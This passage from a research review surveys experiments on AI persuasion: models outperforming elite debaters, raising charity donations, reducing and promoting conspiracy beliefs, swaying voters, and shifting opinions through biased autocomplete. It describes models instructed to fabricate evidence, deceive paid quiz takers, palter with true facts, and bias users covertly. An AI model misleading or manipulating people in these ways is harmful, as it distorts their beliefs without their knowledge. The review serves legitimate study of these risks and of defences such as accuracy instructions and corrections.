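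In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the models to focus on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments.

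The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The four best in each group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, except in a group of randomly chosen online workers. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the models.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay per hour and preparation | Persuasive effect | Models' lead |
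|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | £12, none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140, issues a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30, 16 hours of paid research | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

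The tournament winners came from a four-round contest among 1,154 online workers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten issues, picking positions they expected to argue well. Models still led on every issue, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

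Elite debaters were almost twice as persuasive as randomly chosen online workers, so the models' lead would have looked much larger in a study that used only those workers.

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the models' average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the models in the first two experiments. But each debater held only about 20 conversations in each experiment, so the individual estimates are rough, and the statistical method pulls them towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models', fewer than the 16 or so that chance could produce. The study therefore gives no sign that any of these people was more persuasive than the models on average, though a person could still outdo a model in a particular conversation.

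In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the model

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They first invited the debaters back and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. Debaters could practise against the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the model would have written at any point in an old conversation.

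The debaters learned something, since they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, however, which could be chance. The gap to the models in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. (The first figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because the table pools the models' results from three experiments.)

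Next, the researchers restricted the models' speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas models had produced 294 words in less than a second. In the restricted version, models waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The study's best evidence about why models win is that their arguments were no more persuasive than those of good debaters when the models were held to human speed and length. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the result does not show which matters more. Long answers might be just as persuasive if they arrived more slowly.

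The researchers think the models' advantage comes from the amount of information they provide. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Participants also gave the restricted models lower ratings for how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, while ratings of how well the model understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, on a scale where each doubling of claims counts the same. This agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they compared models with each other.

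The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, which implies that they made only between four and five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as restricted models that made 12. Good debaters may choose their claims better, or something else in how they argue may make up for the difference.

We also don't know why more claims help. Each might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it, which would be a much less rational way to change their minds.

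The advantage of speed and length may also explain why earlier studies found models and people about equally persuasive. Bai and colleagues asked people and models for messages of about the same length. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. These rules removed most of the advantage that models had in 2026. Newer models are probably more persuasive too, but some of the apparent progress since 2022 may come from letting them write without a length limit.

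The rules of the 2026 study may have slowed people down. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept the humans from using AI, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste a full paragraph from a file of prepared answers within seconds. The researchers acknowledge this but did not test how much of the gap such a file would close.

### Raising money for charity

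Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let her donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments.

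Earlier research had found that conversations full of information were better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to take political action. The researchers therefore gave the model the narrower instruction to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the model an extra 21.3 pence:

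21.3 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 3.2

The model was therefore more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average.

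This result answers the objection that models only change people's survey answers. But the participants were giving away part of a small bonus they had just received, which is much easier than setting up a monthly payment from their own bank account. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect of either the model or the canvassers.

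### How far the results reach

Most of the change in opinion also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The models still had a 1.5-point advantage. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but the study did not test this.

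All of the conversations were in writing, and the study did not test the canvassers in person. A canvasser at the door can use her voice and face, and a trial lawyer can rely on her standing in the room. These advantages may help less than expected, because in earlier experiments that the researchers cite, video added little to the effect of political messages.

The participants were also paid volunteers, as in most of these experiments, and did not know their partner. A model that persuades better than a stranger might not persuade better than a friend, family doctor or colleague, who can draw on an existing relationship. None of the human persuaders were experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

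### What "superhuman" can fairly mean

People have used the word "superhuman" for very different results. *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025) applies it to the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4 beat online workers in those debates by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, a margin small enough that a person who debates a little better than average would also count as superhuman.

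The 2026 study supports a stronger use of the word "superhuman", because the models' opponents included some of the best debaters in the world and none of them clearly matched the models. Current models can fairly be called superhuman at persuading willing strangers in short text conversations about policy. Tadepalli similarly describes them as superhuman "on paper".

The models' advantage is real even if, as some would object, they won only by writing faster. Speed is a good reason not to credit them with extraordinary insight into people, but a calculator is also superhuman mainly because it is fast. Chatbots keep their speed outside experiments, where nobody makes them wait 92 seconds before answering.

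The word is misleading if it suggests that people cannot resist. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. That is a large difference, but more than half of the initial opponents who talked to a model still did not support the proposal.

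## Experiments on whether persuasive models inform or mislead

The policy proposals that debaters and models argued over had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether people who changed their minds moved closer to the truth. Other researchers chose subjects where they could check the facts, such as conspiracy theories, quiz questions and factual claims about election candidates. In several experiments, they also told the model to argue for the wrong side, to test whether it persuades as well when the facts are against it.

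### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory she found convincing and write down her reasons. A model condensed her answer into a single statement, and she rated from 0 to 100 how sure she was that it was true. She then discussed it with GPT-4, which had instructions to talk her out of the belief by answering her reasons, and rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

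Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, put the reduction at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments of 2024, which is unusually large for an attempt to correct such beliefs. They also reanalysed 623 participants from the first of these experiments. People who scored one standard deviation below average for open-minded thinking fell 12.2 points further than the control group, and each standard deviation of open-mindedness added about 3.7 points. For a person of average open-mindedness, that implies a reduction of:

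12.2 + 3.7 ≈ 16 points

The title of the 2024 paper describes the change as lasting. If it is, the result differs from the British policy experiments, where most of the effect had faded within ten months. Someone who learns why the main evidence for her belief is wrong may have less reason to return to her old view than someone who heard one side of a policy argument.

*Just the Facts* then tests why the conversations work by repeating the procedure with 1,290 American believers and changing one feature at a time.

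| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 points |
| They told the model to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| They had the model write replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
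| They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points after the standard conversation. A single message that answered the participant's reasons, without a conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

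The groups were so small that each comparison with the standard conversation could reliably detect only a gap of at least six or seven points. Shorter replies, for example, cut the number of factual claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation. At the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in their political experiments, eight or nine fewer claims would reduce the persuasive effect by about 2.6 points, which this experiment would probably have missed. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that more claims persuade better.

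Still, the experiment supports Stafford's good news about human reason. In the versions that used evidence, belief fell by 8.0 points even among people who called their theory very important to their worldview. Belief also fell among people whose friends and family mostly shared it. These results challenge psychologists' frequent assumption that conspiracy beliefs don't respond to evidence because they rest on things like group loyalty or distrust of officials. In the standard conversation, 16.5% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

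These conversations show that people respond to evidence, but the model had the better case in all of them, so they can't show whether people would also respond to invented evidence for a conspiracy theory.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. They chose undecided people because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two directions of persuasion hard to compare.

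In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to make up evidence. It lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, and the results were almost the same. Belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 points when it argued for it. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

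One participant in the second experiment thought the government might be spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence. By the end, the participant was writing about the need to stand up to people in power, and rated the idea at 99.

The experiments had no control group, but the 1.4-point change in *Just the Facts* suggests that people's ratings change little on their own. The averages showed no truth advantage, though there may be one for large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while refutation led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost entirely.

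Participants did not seem to think less of the model for its falsehoods. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. In the first, trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among people the model had misled. The paper's combined analysis of all four experiments gives the opposite ranking for these ratings, so this finding is less secure than the changes in belief. Flattery may be part of the explanation, because arguments for a theory that a participant half believes also affirm her suspicions.

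The second of the four conditions for harmless persuasion was that listeners can inspect the reasons. Participants were free to do so, but this protected them very little because GPT-4o made about 35 claims in a conversation of five or six minutes.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9.

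The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to, and it often argued against the theory while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, the share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief was only 64% as large as without the instruction.

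This is the best evidence so far that developers can create a truth advantage even if listeners do not. But the researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they compared its participants with groups recruited at other times. Operators who want to mislead people will leave the instruction out, so it protects the public only if developers build something like it into the model.

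OpenAI seems to have done so with GPT-5.2. The fourth experiment compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all with their normal safeguards. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. It argued against the theory in most of the others and openly refused in some. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models complied in at least 88% of cases, which shows that ordinary safeguards don't include this protection by default and that models don't acquire it just by becoming more capable.

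The results can be put into the formula for the net effect of persuasion from the earlier illustration, in which q is the share of persuasion that favours true claims, t is the effect of true claims and f is the effect of false ones. People come out no better and no worse when the two sides cancel:

q × t = (1 − q) × f, so q = f ÷ (t + f)

For the ordinary GPT-4o, this gives 11.9 ÷ (12.9 + 11.9) = 0.48. If refuting a conspiracy theory counts as true persuasion and promoting one counts as false, at least 48% of persuasion has to favour the truth for the model to do more good than harm. The table gives the same figure for the other models. This method treats every conspiracy theory as false, which is slightly inaccurate, but an automated check rated 91% of them as false and only 2% as true.

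| Model | Rise when it promoted the theory | Fall when it refuted the theory | False claims when it promoted the theory | Share of persuasion that must favour the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 48% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% | 53% |
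| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% | 39% |

Most of the figures in the last column are close to one half, as they would be if truth made no difference. With the accuracy instruction, however, the model would improve people's beliefs on average even in a society where 70% of persuasion was false.

Of the three frontier models that complied, Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that made-up information did not make models more persuasive. Rand draws the same conclusion from his other experiments. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

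### Misleading people with true statements

Even the accurate version of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model could support the claim that a new vaccine is a secret experiment, without adding anything false, by mentioning that American health officials once left black men with syphilis untreated in order to study them.

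The condition that claims be true therefore needs a stricter reading. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each statement from the truth of the conclusion the statements support, and their results suggest that the two are only loosely related. Fact-checking a transcript line by line would miss much of what misled these participants.

Paltering is harder to prevent than lying because a developer can't forbid true statements. The instruction in the third experiment helped somewhat, since GPT-4o sometimes stopped arguing for a theory once it had to deal with the facts. A stronger rule would require the model to mention the evidence a reasonable person would want before deciding. That would protect people better, but it would also stop a model from advocating for one side, which is legitimate when everyone knows it is doing so.

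### A quiz with money at stake

People who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot lose nothing by being wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a reason to care about being right. Their co-author Philipp Schoenegger is listed first on an earlier version, and people often cite the experiment under his name.

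The researchers recruited 1,242 people online and assigned 888 of them to take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered trivia, misleading puzzles and short-term forecasts, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in late 2024. For each question, their partner received automated instructions to persuade them of either the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

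| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |

The figures in brackets compare each result with the 70.2% that people scored alone. Claude helped and harmed people more than the human persuaders did. Quiz takers could earn more or less with Claude than alone, depending on its instructions.

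Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points and its honest help raised it by 12.2, but there were more correct answers to change than wrong ones. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right and 29.8% wrong, so deception removed 22% of the correct answers they would have given, while honest help removed 41% of the wrong ones. By this measure, honest help was more effective than deception, partly because people who already knew an answer for certain were hard to talk out of it. That protection exists only where people have some knowledge of their own.

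Quiz takers also became more careful. Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. Almost all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice on 60.5% of later questions, instead of 72.6%. Those who had resisted a human persuader in the same way did not become noticeably more suspicious.

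Stafford expected people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable, and this is a small example of that within a single quiz. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and quiz takers may also have tired of Claude's manner, since its messages averaged 70 words to the humans' 14 and relied on repeated patterns of phrasing. But the result suggests that people learn when they can recognise an error, though few chatbot users already know the answer to the question they are asking.

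Confidence may have been part of Claude's advantage. The team counted words that express extremes, such as "completely" and "totally", and found that Claude used more of them and that persuaders who used more of them succeeded more often. Word counts are a crude measure, and these words may merely accompany whatever actually persuaded people. But if confidence itself persuades, quiz takers were reacting to a signal that carried no information, because Claude's confidence did not depend on whether it was telling the truth.

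A second study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, reproduced only part of the result. Its honest advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points over working alone, and its deceptive advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. DeepSeek was no better than the earlier study's human persuaders at leading people to the right answer, but it was better at leading them to the wrong one, which people chose 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 28.2% with a human. The researchers limited this comparison to question types that both studies used, but they had recruited the two groups separately. The experiment confirms that models can mislead people who have money at stake, but it remains unclear how many models would also be better than human persuaders at helping them.

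### Voters in three countries

Most experts would agree on the answers to quiz questions and on whether a conspiracy theory is true, but elections involve questions of value as well as fact, and voters already have loyalties. In December 2025, Rand, Pennycook and their collaborators published experiments in *Nature* that tested whether models could persuade voters before real elections and recorded how accurate the models were.

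The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 and the Polish one 2,118, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Participants said how they felt about the candidates, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one candidate, and then said again how they felt. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

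Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her. Harris supporters who talked to a chatbot for Trump moved 1.51 points towards him according to The Doctor Will See You Now, but more than two according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, according to Rand, chatbots moved a candidate's opponents by about ten points. People who already liked the candidate moved less. An experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue less tied to party loyalty, also produced shifts of more than ten points.

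Some of these shifts were large enough to move participants from one candidate to another. Rand told AFP, in a report published as The Star's *Studies* (2025), that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their stated vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not votes. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the paper, compare the effects with those of political advertising, which is realistically estimated to shift vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' advantage, because the participants had agreed to pay attention.

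When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, about a third of the effect remained. For Trump supporters, that would leave about 1.3 points of the original 3.9. This is enough to show that participants hadn't just been answering politely, but it is a modest change for a candidate to have by polling day.

The researchers coded 27 strategies in the conversations and found that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Chatbots were also more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed the candidate's character. Voters who respond to facts about policy are behaving much as they should under democratic theory.

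Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in every country and with every model tested, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than chatbots for left-leaning ones, even though both were instructed to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in the models' knowledge. The models may have learned from text by each side's supporters and reproduced its mistakes, or they may have had fewer sound arguments available for one side. The published accounts don't establish which explanation is right.

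Whatever the cause, this result is a reason to doubt that instructing a model to be accurate is enough. The instruction made a great difference in the conspiracy experiments, where the model could usually identify which side was right. In an election, however, the same instruction left voters on one side with worse information. Voters could not have noticed the difference from the conversation alone.

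### Warnings and labels

The third condition was that the listener knows who is trying to persuade her and what their interests are. Lawmakers and companies can meet this condition fairly easily by requiring a label, so it matters whether labels protect people.

The AI in the election experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to, according to Nature Asia, the regional site of the journal's publisher. *Just the Facts* compared people who had this warning with people who did not. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it. After the researchers adjusted for people's starting beliefs, the warning could have reduced the effect by as much as 6.1 points or increased it by as much as 2.5. So the experiment doesn't rule out Rand's unpublished result, in which a reminder about mistakes and one-sided instructions halved the effect. That reminder also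 gave people a reason to doubt what the AI told them, whereas the warning in *Just the Facts* told them that the AI would try to change their minds.

A weak effect may not be a problem here, because participants in *Just the Facts* mostly heard sound arguments against false theories, and a sound argument doesn't become worse when the speaker admits to wanting to persuade. An ideal warning would weaken only dishonest persuasion, but no one has shown that a general label does this. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, the consent form stated that information in the study might not be accurate, and people still moved 12 or more points towards false theories. This was a weak test of whether warnings work, since many participants skim consent forms and there was no comparison group without the statement.

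Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make them harder to persuade. Liu and colleagues cite a study in Hebrew by Havin and colleagues, in which models were as persuasive as people on controversial subjects even though participants knew whether they were talking to a model or a person. In 2025, Boissin and colleagues found that conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought it was human. Both results suggest that the content of an argument matters more than whether people think it comes from an AI or a human.

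An AI label might make people who trust AI more open to an argument, which supporters of labels may not expect. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that belief in conspiracy theories fell by a further 2.1 points for each step of trust in AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In the experiments where the AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Even among people with little trust in AI, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10.7 points.

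### When people do not notice the persuasion

Writing assistants that suggest the next few words can influence people without openly presenting an argument. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its bias, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

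*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a larger study, was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its abstract, which beSpacific reproduces, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* explains that people wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests or people with serious criminal convictions should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side.

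The views of people who used the assistant moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. There are four steps between the ends of that scale, so the shift is equal to:

0.5 ÷ 4 × 100 = 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100

This effect is about as large as that of a whole conversation with a persuasive model, though the scales are not strictly comparable. People's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested words. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own opinions.

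Warnings about possible bias or misinformation did not meaningfully reduce the effect. This is stronger evidence against warnings than the result from *Just the Facts*, because the influence here was both biased and hidden, and a warning ought to help in that case. The warnings probably failed because they prepare people to question claims, and the assistant makes hardly any. It finishes the user's own sentence, so she may treat the thought as hers, whereas someone arguing with a chatbot knows which statement she is disputing.

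In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, this is a harm of process, because the assistant gives users no reason that they could inspect and reject.

Disclosure is still worth having. A user who knows that her writing assistant favours one side can switch it off or choose another, and a journalist who learns of the bias can report on the company. Labelling also shows respect for people, whether or not they act on the label. But a label informs people without necessarily protecting them, so labelling a chatbot does not by itself make it safe to use for persuasion.

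### Hearing the other side

The remaining condition, that the listener can hear rival views, worked better than disclosure. Before participants left the study, the researchers told everyone whom a model had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory that they had probably seen false claims. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted those claims in a further conversation.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. After the ordinary GPT-4o had misled people, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below the start. The person whose belief about aircraft and chemicals had risen from 49 to 99 ended at 10. In the fourth experiment, people whom a model had talked out of a theory stayed persuaded after the same kind of follow-up. The correction thus undid persuasion toward false beliefs while leaving persuasion toward accurate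 ones in place, which no warning in these experiments has been shown to do.

The conditions for correction were nearly ideal, though. The correction came immediately, from a model that had the full transcript and the misleading model's instructions, and the people receiving it had already been unsure. Outside a study, the people who could correct a falsehood usually don't know that a chatbot has told it to anyone. The experiments also don't show how well a correction works after someone has repeated the theory to friends for weeks.

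People's public statements may favour the truth more than their private beliefs do. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after conversations with Grok, but either rise could be due to chance. There was no clear change after conversations with Gemini.

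People may be more cautious about repeating a claim that could embarrass them. If real posts follow the same pattern, people who have abandoned a conspiracy theory will speak up more than people who have just adopted one, so others will hear more from the accurate side. Costello and colleagues think this could give refutation an advantage where chatbots on both sides compete. The researchers asked participants only what they would post, because having them spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical. They also did not test two competing chatbots on the same person. Their optimism also depends on people misled by a chatbot eventually encountering someone who disagrees.

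## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers bring a persuader and a listener together and pay the listener to stay. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to bring them together, and even a very persuasive model has no influence on people who never talk to it.

### From ability to influence

Suppose a campaign builds a chatbot to win votes for a candidate. The campaign has to reach voters and hold their attention long enough for the chatbot to make its case. The chatbot then has to change their minds, and the change has to last until polling day. The voters also have to turn out and vote accordingly, despite having heard from the other side.

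| Step | In most experiments | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Researchers recruit and pay them | The persuader has to find or buy an audience |
| Holding their attention | Participants agree to a conversation | People can leave after one sentence |
| Changing a belief | Researchers measure this directly | Usually nobody measures it |
| Making it last | Some researchers check weeks or months later | The change has to survive until the person acts |
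| Turning it into action | Few researchers measure this | People have to vote, pay or sign |
| Surviving rival messages | Participants hear one persuader | Opponents, friends and the news reply |

The losses at each step multiply. A chatbot that convinces half of its listeners still convinces almost no one if only one person in 10,000 listens, and improving the model does little to enlarge its audience. The evidence on the later steps is mixed. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the election experiments, and models raised more money than professional canvassers, though the donations came only from a £1 bonus.

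### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of reaching people as well as persuading them. They first ran two persuasion experiments. In December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked to participants about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the cheaper tuition that state colleges offer residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. The conversations and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the model was no more persuasive than the advertisements.

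The researchers then paid to find people who would talk to a chatbot. They assumed each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in the first experiment. At that rate, 20 conversations would win one vote.

| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
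| Prolific, the website for paid studies | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation on Meta. Almost all of the money went on getting people to talk.

For ordinary campaigning, the researchers used YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than participants in a study, so the researchers assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, or 0.05 percentage points:

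$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that only 1% of an advertisement's effect would survive outside the study, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of an advertisement to about $7 per persuaded voter. The comparison also assumes that the chatbot would keep all of its effect, although Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. The chatbot's $53 figure includes anyone who typed a single message, and it rises to about $73 if we count only people who typed at least two. The study therefore does not establish that chatbots are cheaper, and at the experts' median estimate they would be several times more expensive.

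The figures do show how much a chatbot loses by needing a reply. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If one in 20 of those changed her mind, the share of viewers persuaded would be:

(73 ÷ 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 0.044%

Viewers only have to sit through a YouTube advertisement, so it would still persuade 0.05% of them even if it were only a hundredth as persuasive as it was in the survey.

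Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not then pose a substantial threat to democratic societies. The chatbots were about as persuasive as existing methods, and it was hard to find large numbers of people willing to listen to them. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to win about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might win 57,000, which is probably an upper limit because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers. The researchers' claim that ordinary advertising is easier to scale is less well supported, because they estimated that a month on YouTube would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, about the same rate per person as the Meta advertisement.

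The models in the study date from October 2024 and February 2025, and newer frontier models have since proved more persuasive than campaign advertisements in experiments. A model twice as persuasive would cut the $48 figure to $24 and raise the 5,500 votes to 11,000, but would not make people more willing to start a conversation. Changes in how people use chatbots are therefore more likely to make the conclusion out of date than more persuasive models are. By one estimate, the leading chatbots already had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and a voter who regularly uses one can ask it about an election without an advertisement prompting her to.

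### Simon's prediction and Tadepalli's comparison

Simon took a similar view in September 2026. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that could persuade anyone to quit smoking would help only the smokers who talked to it.

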